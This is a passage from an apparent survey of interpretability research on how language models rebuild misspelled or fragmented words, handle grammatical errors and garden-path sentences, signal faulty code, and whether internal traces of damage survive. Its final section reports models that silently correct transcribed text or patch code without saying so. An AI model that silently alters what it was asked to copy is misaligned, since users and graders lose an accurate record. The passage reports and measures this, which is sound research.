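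For pairs that share the first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the same patch closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of that layer's feed-forward part closed 53%. So attention carries a signal from the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward part combines that signal with the last fragment. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

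A model can fail to merge a word's fragments even when every letter is correct. When the researchers split "advanced" into "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it took the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet". Some of the harm from typos may therefore come from how the word is split rather than from the wrong letter.

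### When the fragments do not spell a word

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their test with typos made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. The hidden state matched the correct word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer. This is the most direct evidence that a model maps a misspelled word onto the intended one. The model may have failed to restore the remaining third, or it may have represented them in a way this comparison misses.

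Tsuji and colleagues looked for the components that rebuild misspelled words. They gave models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, here "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the tokens that mattered most to the answer. A single typo reduced accuracy from 100% to 86% in Gemma 2 2B and to 95% in the larger Gemma 2 27B.

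A neuron that responds to "you" + "neg" might be responding only to the extra token. The researchers therefore made a third version of each definition, which had no typo but was split into as many tokens as the misspelled one, for example "y" + "oung". They then gave each neuron *n* a score:

Δ(*n*) = *s*_typo(*n*) − max [ *s*_clean(*n*), *s*_split(*n*) ]

Here *s* is the neuron's average activation at the affected word and at the position where the model predicts the answer. A high score means the neuron is more active with a typo than with either correct version. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% of neurons *typo neurons*.

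All three model families had many of these neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the first fifth of the layers but few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last fifth. Based on earlier work about what such layers usually do, Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the early and late neurons repair typos using nearby tokens, and that the middle ones use the wider context. The score includes the position just before the answer, so the late neurons might also rank highly simply because a typo makes the model less sure what to answer.

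The researchers then switched the typo neurons off and compared the effect with switching off equally many random neurons. These are the accuracies for two of the ten models:

| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean definitions | Definitions with one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | random | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| | typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | none | 1.00 | 0.96 |
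| | random | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| | typo neurons | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Disabling the typo neurons lowered accuracy on clean text in all ten models, always by more than disabling random neurons did. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell by 16 points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelled ones, while in Qwen 2.5 32B it fell more on misspelled ones. The neurons therefore do more than detect errors, and Tsuji and colleagues conclude that they probably also process grammar or word structure in general.

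Their method also can't separate neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt. For a partial answer, they compared 100 definitions that Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. In the 9B and 27B models, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the model failed. In all three sizes, more were between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers when the model succeeded, so that region is the better place to look for repair.

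The results for attention heads are harder to interpret. The heads that changed most in response to typos tended to spread their attention more evenly over the text. A model might do this to work out the damaged word from its context, or to answer without that word. Tests that switched off these *typo heads* were inconclusive. In Gemma 2 27B, switching them off reduced accuracy on clean text to 0.69, but switching off random heads reduced it to 0.35. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the typo heads mattered far more than random ones, but this was also true on clean text.

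### One character at a time

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, took fragmentation to its limit by giving models every character as a separate token. Nothing in this input is misspelled, so the experiment tests merging without any need for correction. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated a recovery score:

*R*(*ℓ*) = |*T* ∩ *P*(*ℓ*)| / |*T*|

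*T* is the set of distinct tokens that the tokenizer normally produces for the text. *P*(*ℓ*) contains the five vocabulary tokens that best match each hidden state at layer *ℓ*, pooled over all positions. If a question normally has ten distinct tokens and seven are in the pool, the score is 70%. Pooling could give credit for a word that appears in the wrong place, but restricting matches to the positions of a word's own letters lowered the scores only slightly.

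The researchers used two interventions to test whether the models use the recovered words. In the first, they took the hidden states at a word's letters and removed the direction that points towards that word, much as Singh did with bracket depth.

That direction is the word's *output embedding*, the vector the model uses to calculate how likely the word is to come next. Accuracy dropped substantially when removal began in the early layers and continued to the end, but changed little when removal began late. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were readable in the early layers, but removing those greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the others became readable later, when removing them had little effect. The model seems to rely on a word most in the early layers, and less once it has processed the context.

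This test is less clear for Qwen2.5-7B. The recovery score uses input embeddings, while the removal uses output embeddings. These are the same vectors in the Gemma 2 models but differ in Qwen2.5-7B, so the intervention there may have removed something other than what the score measured.

The second intervention stopped the letters of a word from attending to one another. Blocking this attention in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores, and accuracy fell much more when the blocking began early than when it began late. In one example, blocking attention only among the letters of "France" in a question about its capital reduced the probability of "Paris" from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still favored capital cities, but it had largely lost the information about which country the question named.

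These results suggest that rebuilding words helps a model cope with fragmented input. They do not explain why some model families cope better than others, as the scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, make clear:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Change with separate characters | Highest recovery score in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
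| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Llama recovers more words than Qwen but loses about fifteen times as much accuracy. Timing might explain part of the difference, because Llama recovers most of its words too late to use them. But Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points even though its recovery across layers is broadly similar to that of Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-3B is about as large as the Llama model and lost only 6.7 points, so size does not explain the gap either.

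Within a model family, stronger recovery in the early layers goes with smaller losses. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, respectively. But larger models are better at many things, so this is weak evidence that recovery causes the improvement. Qwen also recovered only 39% of tokens with five or more letters, so it must either manage without many of the longer words or represent them in a form that the score doesn't detect.

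### Which compiler strategy does this resemble?

This rebuilding most closely resembles local repair during lexing, before parsing begins. The repair targets a word the model learned in training and relies mostly on that word's own fragments. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the 100 tokens of context before each word, retrieval rates were only slightly lower.

Language models rebuild words and parse sentences in a less strict order than a compiler, where the scanner passes finished tokens to the parser. In Llama2-7B, a misspelled word matches its correct form most closely about halfway through the layers, and earlier layers may already have started on the structure of the sentence. Because of causal masking, a model that reads "a youneg swan" also has to rebuild "young" at "neg" without using "swan".

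Minimum-distance repair over tokens would turn "you" + "neg" into the valid word "you" rather than "young", because deleting "neg" takes one edit, while producing "young" takes two, a substitution and a deletion. "Youneg" and "young" are close only when compared letter by letter, and the model does not receive the letters. If it restores "young", it must have learned in training that these two tokens can stand for that word.

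It is also unclear whether a model evaluates several corrections at once, as an error-correcting Earley parser would. The misspelling "fom" is one letter away from "from", "form" and "foam". Kaplan and colleagues recorded only whether the closest word was the intended one, but their method could also track all three candidates through the layers and test whether the preceding words change their ranking.

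### Does the original spelling survive?

In principle, the hidden states always preserve the original text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different inputs produce different hidden states, and reports no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. It also presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from those states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the last layer's states across all positions determine the text uniquely, but recovering it efficiently is difficult. Because of causal masking, rebuilding the word at "neg" also cannot change the hidden states at the earlier "you".

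Information that a special algorithm can extract may still be hard for a simple probe, or for the model's later layers, to read. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single hidden state. At the last token of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, for that token and the ones before it. In multi-token names, the tokens before the last did not show this "erasure". If misspelled words behave the same way, the hidden state at "neg" would stop showing which token was there within the early layers. However, the study covered only correct spellings, and fragments that fail to merge might remain readable through more layers.

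In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a typo sharply changes the hidden state at the mistyped token at every depth they measured, but that the difference shrinks to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

A probe may be able to detect even a small difference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines Korean, in which letters combine into syllable blocks. A typo can turn one block into another valid one or break it into loose letters. Lee and Lee trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last input token, using three types of typo, and tested it on a fourth type in new questions. Its average ROC-AUC was between 0.905 and 0.943 across four models. When only 5% of the syllables were damaged, it was still between 0.79 and 0.85.

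The hidden states shifted in a similar way whether or not the model answered correctly, so the probe was not simply detecting wrong answers. The probe can be used to tell that the text contained a typo, but not what the writer typed. Lee and Lee chose the layer where clean and damaged inputs differed most, which was layer 9 or 10 in three models and layer 18 in the fourth, so their results do not show how much of the signal remains at the final layer.

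In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models to spell single tokens and trained probes to predict each letter from the hidden state just before the model wrote it. The probes were partly accurate in the early layers, less accurate in the middle layers and almost perfect near the end. By the late layers the model is preparing to write the letter, so the rise in accuracy there does not show that the input's spelling survived to that point.

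Their tokens contained no typos, but the same method could show which spelling a model keeps. Suppose a model has to spell "youneg" and has written "y o u n". A probe on the late layers should find "e" as the next letter if the model works from the original fragments, or "g" if it works from the repaired word. No published study seems to have tried this.

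## Damaged sentences and faulty code: detection, correction and the trace left behind

The damage in "youneg" is inside one word, whereas "an report" consists of two correct words that break a rule of English when combined, so a model needs the context to detect the mistake. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (Yin, Long and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple classifiers could locate such mistakes from the hidden states of BERT and two other pretrained models. This is evidence that models detect the mistakes, but it leaves open whether they also correct the wrong word and whether a probe can still find the mistake afterwards.

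### One wrong word in a translation model

*A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) examines both questions in translation models. In these models, an *encoder* turns the source sentence into hidden states, and a second network produces the translation from them. The encoder has no causal masking, so the hidden state at a wrong word can draw on the words before and after it.

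The researchers took speeches from the European Parliament and, where possible, put one error into each sentence. They replaced an article or a preposition with a wrong one, or switched a noun between singular and plural. Across four models translating from English to Spanish, one error lowered translation quality by 0.66 to 1.36 points on COMET, an automatic metric. The same models scored 76 to 79 on clean sentences.

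For each encoder layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to label every word as right or wrong. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that the probe flags. F1 rose over roughly the first half of the layers and then mostly levelled off. For article errors, it was already 0.7 at layer 1. For noun-number errors in English, it started near zero and never passed 0.48, although it reached 0.84 in French. Issam and colleagues point out that French articles and adjectives also show number, which makes a mismatch easier to find. In English, switching a noun between singular and plural may leave no mismatch. "The committee approved the report" and "The committee approved the reports" are both grammatical, so either one is wrong only by comparison with the original.

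To look for correction, they measured how far the wrong words' hidden states were from those of the right words in the same sentences:

distance = 1 − CKA(*W*_wrong, *W*_right)

Each *W* is a table with one hidden state per sentence. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether sentences that lie close together in one table also lie close together in the other, and equals 1 when the two patterns match. The distance generally shrank from layer to layer, but for prepositions it grew again in the deeper layers. The two words have the same role and neighbours, so their hidden states would converge somewhat as the encoder mixes in context, even without correction.

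Further training distinguished between the two explanations. The researchers trained one copy of each encoder on sentences with errors, paired with correct translations, and another copy on the clean versions of those sentences. Article errors lowered the NLLB model's translation quality by 0.74 points before this training, 0.68 after clean training and 0.01 after noisy training. Noisy training did not worsen translations of clean text. It also brought the distance between wrong and right words close to zero in most cases, which clean training did not.

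After the noisy training, probes still found the errors in the lower layers, but their F1 scores fell in the deeper ones. For the original and clean-trained encoders, F1 generally held steady across layers. Issam and colleagues plot the decline but don't state its size. They attribute it to the deeper layers turning the wrong word into the right one, which leaves the probe less to find. This is the study's most important result for oversight, because the training that made the models robust also removed some of the evidence of the errors.

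The distance measure alone could not have shown that the trace fades, because CKA subtracts each table's average before comparing them and so ignores any shift that all the wrong words share. An encoder could mark errors by adding the same vector to every wrong word, and the distance would still be zero. The falling F1 is therefore better evidence, but the probes read only the wrong word's own position, and neighbouring words might still carry a sign of the error.

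Issam and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible. They switched off one head at a time and measured the distance between the wrong word and its correct form in the next layer. If switching off a head increased the distance, that head had been helping to correct the word, and they called it a *Robustness Head*. These heads attended to words that help determine the correct form. For English articles, they focused on adjectives and nouns, which makes sense because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. For French articles, they focused mainly on nouns, since French adjectives usually follow the noun.

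Noisy training barely changed where these heads attended. In one French case, average attention to adjectives rose from 0.030 to 0.035. The larger change was in the deeper layers, where the heads with the most influence on the wrong word were more often the ones that corrected it. The study measured these effects only on hidden states, so it does not show how much the translations depend on the heads.

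### Prompts with many errors

One wrong article is mild damage. Garg and Beck went much further with five pretrained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged between 10% and 100% of a question or passage in one of four ways, shown here on the first sentence of a science question:

| Damage | Result |
|---|---|
| None | George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing them. |
| Deleted words | George wants to hands rubbing. |
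| Replaced words | an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them. |
| Shuffled letters | George wnats to wram his hndas quickly by rubbing tehm. |
| Added sentences | George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing them. Dolphins jump water. |

The added sentences test distraction more than malformed input, and they did the least harm. Deleting and replacing words did the most.

Word replacement always left the answer choices intact, but it turned the rest of this question into "and an and will produce an but of?" A model that still chooses "dry palms" may have worked backwards from the choices. Garg and Beck call an example "repaired" whenever the answer is right, but a right answer shows only recovery, not that the model reconstructed the question.

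They used activation patching to trace how the damage affects the answer. In their ten-layer model of number sequences, they replaced hidden states in the damaged run with those from the clean run and measured how much the score of the correct next number changed. At the first layer, patching a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching clean positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all the effect came from patching the position where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

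Much of this pattern follows from how transformers work, though Garg and Beck describe it as a two-phase process of restoration. Before any attention, the hidden states at clean positions are the same in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. In the last layer, only the final position can affect the prediction. The result shows the depth at which the damage's influence moves to other positions, but not that the model restored the damaged items. It also doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, because the researchers averaged the absolute size of the changes.

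No single layer's attention seems essential. With 30% of the numbers replaced by zeros, the ten-layer model was right 67% of the time. Making all eight heads in one layer attend evenly to every earlier position lowered accuracy only to 65%, averaged over the choice of layer. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket models, by contrast, blocking a single attention connection ruined performance. The rule behind a long number sequence shows up many times in it, whereas only one position in a bracket string shows which bracket is still open.

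### Reading the damage and predicting failure

A linear probe on the prompt's final token distinguished damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly. On the science questions, its average ROC-AUC across the four kinds of damage was 0.95 to 0.97 after the first layer, depending on the model, and about 0.99 at the last layer tested. However, most of these prompts were heavily damaged, and Lee and Lee's similar probe for Korean was less accurate when the damage was light.

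The small number models show how much the type of damage matters:

| Damage to the number sequence | ROC-AUC, first layer | Highest | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers replaced by 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Replaced by a number outside the sequence's range | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Replaced by a number within the range | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

A zero stands out immediately, but the model has to compare a plausible wrong number with the rest of the sequence to notice it, which takes several layers. By the same reasoning, a probe on the first layer of a language model should detect "hndas" easily but have more trouble with a real word in the wrong place.

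Garg and Beck also trained a probe to predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would answer a damaged prompt wrongly. The probe reads the first layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and needs no clean version for comparison. Its average ROC-AUC was between 0.75 and 0.80 across the five models. Of the 10% of prompts it rated riskiest, 58% to 77% failed, and these made up 16% to 33% of all failures. That share is low partly because the probe flagged so few prompts. If 40% of prompts fail, even a perfect probe that flags only 10% of them can catch just a quarter of the failures.

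This probe may not specifically measure failed repair. These scores combine lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the probe can do well just by estimating how much of the text is broken. The label also depends only on the answer to the damaged prompt, so the probe may pick out questions that the model would get wrong anyway. These problems don't matter much if the aim is to decide which answers to check, but they limit what we can infer about the mechanism.

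Another test compared how smoothly the model responds to damage when it recovers and when it fails. Let *h* be the clean hidden state at the final position, *e* the change caused by the damage, and *g* the score of the answer the model gave to the clean prompt. If the later layers respond in a straight line, moving a fraction *α* of the way towards the damaged state should change the score by

*g*(*h* + *αe*) − *g*(*h*) ≈ *α* ∇*g* · *e*

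At a quarter of the distance, the estimate was close for both recovered and failed examples. At the full distance, its error in late layers was six to eight times larger for the failed ones. Garg and Beck conclude that failures happen where the response is sharply curved. Part of the gap may be built into the comparison, since an example usually fails because the right answer's score has changed a lot.

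Training on damaged sequences made the ten-layer model much more tolerant of damage. After training on sequences with half the numbers set to zero, it was still right half the time with 90% of the numbers damaged, compared with 40% for the original model. Its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Training with 90% zeros cut clean accuracy to 60%. For Llama-3-8B, similar training helped most on reading comprehension, and no single level of damage was best for every task.

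### What artificial damage leaves out

In all these tests, the researchers chose damage that left the right answer unchanged, but real mistakes can change it. One of Garg and Beck's passages cites a 2010 survey, and shuffling the letters and digits turned the year into 2100. The question asked about a percentage, so the answer stayed the same. If it had asked for the year, a model could have copied "2100" or guessed that the writer meant something else. Scoring against the original would not have reflected that a reader who sees only the damaged passage cannot tell which year is right.

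Models handle random damage better than damage chosen to cause trouble. Yin and colleagues modelled their errors on those in essays by non-native speakers. Errors placed at random, in proportion to how often students made them, changed between 2% and 10% of the predictions that models had previously got right on four language tasks. When a search algorithm chose where to put the errors, they changed as many as 81%. High accuracy under random damage is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on inputs that someone has damaged on purpose.

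### Sentences that mislead the reader

When a parser reaches `)` in `( [ x ) ; x`, it has to give up the analysis it was building. Some grammatical sentences, which linguists call *garden-path sentences*, force readers to do the same. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted, until "ran" shows that it is the subject of the next clause. Researchers can use such sentences to test whether a model holds several analyses at once, as an Earley parser does, and what happens to the one it gives up.

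Hanna and Mueller's features suggested that the model represented both readings at once, and they confirmed this with a probe that estimates how two words relate grammatically. The probe gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. But their two sets of features did not fully explain the small model's behaviour. The sets scored 0.20 and 3.48 on a scale where 1 means that the chosen features alone reproduce the model's preference.

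Evidence from sparse autoencoders also depends on how the tool breaks up the hidden states. In *The old man the boat*, another garden-path sentence, "man" is a verb. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that similarities between the words' ordinary sparse-autoencoder codes differed sharply between sentences like this and control sentences. One component of a method designed to follow how text unfolds over time hardly changed.

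It is tempting to infer the number of readings from how surprised a model is when the sentence takes its turn. People slow down a great deal at that point, while language models are only slightly surprised, perhaps because they had kept the correct reading in play. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested the idea with models that parse explicitly and can hold a fixed number *k* of parses. (These are recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.) The probability of the next word is then an average over the parses *s*:

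P(next word) = Σ P(next word | *s*) × P(*s*)

The researchers varied *k*, the number of parses a model could hold, from 1 to 1,000. Holding fewer parses raised the models' surprise, but not nearly enough to match human readers, even when the researchers removed every parse that fitted the correct reading. Low surprise is therefore weak evidence that a model was holding several parses.

Hanna and Mueller also considered two ways Gemma 2 2B might answer questions about a completed sentence. They define repair as reusing the earlier grammatical features, and reanalysis as building new ones from the words. The features behind the model's answers were mostly non-grammatical and fitted neither description. Some promoted "yes" and were also active on phrases such as "Of course". Hanna and Mueller caution that a model can represent two readings without registering that the sentence is ambiguous.

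### The abandoned reading stays in use

Causal masking prevents "ran" from changing the hidden states at "the deer", which the model computed while the deer still looked like an object. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether the model still uses those states when it processes later text. After a garden-path sentence, the model read the beginning of a new one, such as "While the nurse washed". Ding measured how strongly it preferred the continuation "the baby," (the baby as the object) to ", the baby" (the baby as the start of a new clause).

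A missing comma might itself encourage the model to leave out commas, and the verb might matter too. Ding controlled for both by comparing four versions of the first sentence:

effect = (*hunted*, no comma − *slept*, no comma) − (*hunted*, comma − *slept*, comma)

The verb "sleep" can't take "the deer" as its object, so the misleading reading arises only in the first version. Across 22 models, the abandoned reading raised the natural log odds of an object in the next sentence by an average of 0.72, roughly doubling the odds. This was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really was the object.

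Patching showed that the effect comes mostly from the hidden states at "the deer". When Ding replaced them with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is a subject from the start, only 37% of the effect remained across nine models. Almost none remained in the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left the effect intact.

The first sentence influenced those later states in a different way. The more surprising its turn was, the higher the probability many models gave to a similar turn in the next sentence. Some models also wrote new garden-path sentences in up to 29% of continuations, compared with at most 2.4% when the first sentence had a comma. This resembles the mode switch in Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which made more errors after reading a damaged prefix.

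An Earley parser also leaves abandoned items in its earlier lists, but they have no further effect unless a later step completes them. In a transformer, an abandoned analysis can keep influencing the text long after a later word rules it out. If this carries over to malformed input, a model that has treated `[` as a stray bracket may still be influenced by the hidden state that represented `x` as inside the bracket.

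Even an explicit correction does not remove the influence of the earlier version. Ding gave models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then asked them to confirm the day. In a control, the first statement put a dinner on Thursday instead. Eight of nine models were more likely to answer "Thursday" after the corrected statement than in the control. Ding concludes that adding a correction is less effective than deleting the wrong text.

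### Internal signals of faulty code

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and found a feature that responded to bugs in code. It is one of the best-known internal signals of an error. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomes this feature but warns against naming features after the examples that activate them most. For instance, the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge was mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. A "bug" feature could likewise be active on plenty of sound code.

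Later studies measured such signals more systematically. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a feature direction that predicted faulty code with an F1 of 0.82, while the best direction for correct code reached only 0.50. Changing the model's hidden states along such directions fixed 4% of the errors but broke 15% of the correct programs. The directions came from a base version of Gemma 2 and still worked after the model was trained to follow instructions.

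Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, examined how much this kind of signal depends on how researchers extract it. In one method, they averaged a model's hidden states over correct programs, subtracted the average for incorrect ones, and used the resulting direction to score new programs. They tested whether these scores could identify the one correct program out of four, a task where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

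On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that use external libraries, the best version of this method succeeded 71% to 77% of the time with four models when the direction came from other tasks in the same collection. For Mistral-7B, its success rate fell from 73.5% to 36.3% when the direction came from a different collection, and to 24.6%, no better than guessing, when it came from tasks written by a language model. Another version transferred better, at 60.0%. On HumanEval, a simpler collection, Qwen succeeded about 79% of the time with directions from either source.

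Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the correct and incorrect programs differed in too many ways, such as style and variable names, so they made pairs that differed only in a single bug, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`. On BigCodeBench, directions from these pairs separated other pairs of the same kind very well but did not help rank programs that models had actually written. Most experiments on malformed input use similar pairs of clean text and a deliberately damaged copy. A probe trained on them may also learn to recognise the experimenters' edits and do much worse on natural mistakes.

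A model's hidden states can also show in advance that it is likely to write faulty code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe applied to Qwen3-4B's hidden states at the end of a programming task, before the model began its answer. The probe predicted whether the program would work, with a ROC-AUC of 0.84, while predictions based on prompt length scored 0.66. The study also tested whether the hidden states change in a characteristic way between a failed program and its successful repair, but the model repaired too few programs to measure this.

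Nearly all of this work concerns programs that parse correctly but do the wrong thing, so it provides little evidence about syntax errors. To detect a missing bracket, a model has to keep track of the open ones, and some models do this poorly. *Failure by Interference* reports that every model tested could close one or two round brackets in a simple line of code. Most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never closed four correctly. These tests used intact code and included many older models.

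### Does repair erase the trace?

Issam and colleagues found a trace that weakens after robustness training, while Garg and Beck found one that is nearly perfect to the end. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Issam and colleagues | Garg and Beck, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | one word per sentence | 10% to 100% of a question or passage |
| Position the probe reads | the wrong word | the last token of the prompt |
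| Words available at that position | the whole sentence | the whole prompt |
| Without robustness training | readable, mostly level after the middle layers | readable from the first layer to the last |
| After robustness training | harder to read in the deeper layers | not reported |

In Garg and Beck's experiments, models without special training still carried detectable evidence of damage even when they answered correctly. The researchers did not score their damage probe separately on the prompts that models answered correctly, but we can work out a lower limit from the overall ROC-AUC, which is an average over the damaged prompts. If the overall figure is 0.99 and the model answered half of the damaged prompts correctly, the figure for that half must be at least 0.98, because the other half cannot score above 1. If the model answered only a quarter correctly, the figure for that quarter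 must be at least 0.96.

Robustness training may change whether a model retains information about earlier mistakes. This information helps the model predict ordinary text, but it brings no benefit when the target output is the same for damaged and clean input. Issam and colleagues trained their encoders this way, and developers do something similar when they train a chat model to give a polished answer to a badly typed question.

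However, a model may stop using information but still retain it, as Li, Zheng and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning. The code-error directions in Gemma 2 also survived instruction training. The only direct evidence that training on damaged input weakens the trace of an error comes from Issam and colleagues, who studied translation encoders. They expect text-generating models to behave similarly, especially in their early layers, but did not test any.

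Garg and Beck trained both the ten-layer model and Llama-3-8B on damaged input, but they report no damage probe of either model after that training. Running the probe again, layer by layer and separately for correct and incorrect answers, would show whether the trace fades in models that generate text. If it fades only in the later layers, as in the translation encoders, a probe of the early layers would still detect the damage.

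## Whether the model says that it repaired something

In Garg and Beck's experiments, a probe could distinguish damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, but a user sees only the answer. If the answer doesn't mention the damage, the model may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it without mentioning it.

### Copying, transcribing and grading

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a paper from Amazon, counts silent corrections by testing how 15 systems transcribe clear images of 1,455 single-page documents in which about 5% of the characters were damaged. For English pages with scrambled words, it reports how often a wrong transcription was the original, unscrambled word.

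| System | Scrambled words it got wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original | Restored, out of all scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional character recognition) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.4% | 24% | about 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | about 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | about 4.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. (The paper's text describes the third column as a share of all scrambled words, but that can't be right, because the share would exceed the total error rate.) Silent correction is rare for any one word, but with about 44 scrambled words on a page, olmOCR restores roughly one per page and InternVL roughly two. Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so a general-purpose model can read damaged text without rewriting it.

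The researchers prompted the general-purpose models to output only the document text, so the models had no place to note a correction. They also turned on visible reasoning in two Qwen models and told them not to correct anything. One wrote no reasoning, and the other produced an empty reasoning block.

To test whether a model detects scrambled words, researchers highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original in 20 of 409 scrambled cases, all of them words of seven letters or fewer. On average, its attention to a scrambled word was about twice its attention to the intact one in an early layer and again in a late one. The researchers conclude that the model detects the damage but doesn't act on it.

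The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The attention figures are averages over all the scrambled words, and the model restored only one in twenty. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the model's final-layer activations were most like those for the intact word, so the model may have registered the damage least in these cases. The similarity is partly a result of the restoration itself, because the researchers measured it at the position where the model is about to write its answer, and a model about to write "problem" will be in a similar state whether the input contains "problem" or "prbolem".

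Not every change in a copy is a correction. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that if a model has a chance *ε* of getting each token wrong, its chance of copying *T* tokens perfectly is about (1 − *ε*)^*T*. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the model copies 10,000 tokens perfectly only about 37% of the time. The paper adds that training a model to be helpful and concise may lead it to summarise or restructure long data. Researchers therefore need to check that a changed word matches a plausible original before they count it as a repair, as the Amazon team did.

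A silent correction can change a student's grade. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) tests models that transcribe university students' handwritten solutions, and GPT-5.1 then grades the transcriptions. One of the paper's measures is the share of transcription errors that lead to a grading error. If a model transcribes a student's wrong sign as the right one, the mistake is missing from the text that GPT-5.1 grades, and the student gets full marks. The measure would count this case but would not distinguish it from an ordinary misreading that also changed the grade.

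### Tracing code and following faulty instructions

Programmers often use a trace, a step-by-step record of what a program does, to find where the program fails. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025), researchers asked a model to predict such traces. In the samples they read by hand, the model consistently tidied the code's formatting and sometimes also patched the code so that the expected failure never occurred. The paper doesn't report how often the model patched the code.

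Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, measured a related error. They took common functions, such as sorting and searching, and changed one operator, keyword or number in each so that the function still ran but gave a different output. They then asked ten models to predict the new output and counted how often they gave the original function's output instead.

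| Model | Familiar functions, altered | Randomly generated programs, altered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 55.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The difference between the columns suggests that familiarity causes the error. In noisy-channel terms, the ordinary version of a sorting function has a high prior, while a randomly generated program has no ordinary version. These programs contain no syntax errors, so a model that goes back to the familiar version is repairing something that wasn't broken. The reasoning models from early 2025 almost never did this. The study didn't record whether the models mentioned that the code looked odd.

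False premises raise the same problem in ordinary requests. The impossible chess position that most models scored anyway was one example. *RPCBench* (2026) tests this with requests for recommendations, including 1,867 inconsistent premises and 1,300 that leave out something necessary. Its main measure is the share of requests for which the final response points out the problem:

detection rate = (responses that identify the faulty premise) / (all requests)

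The measure uses only the final response, so a model that detects a contradiction and works around it without saying so scores the same as one that misses it. That is the right choice for judging what users learn, but it can't show where the information was lost.

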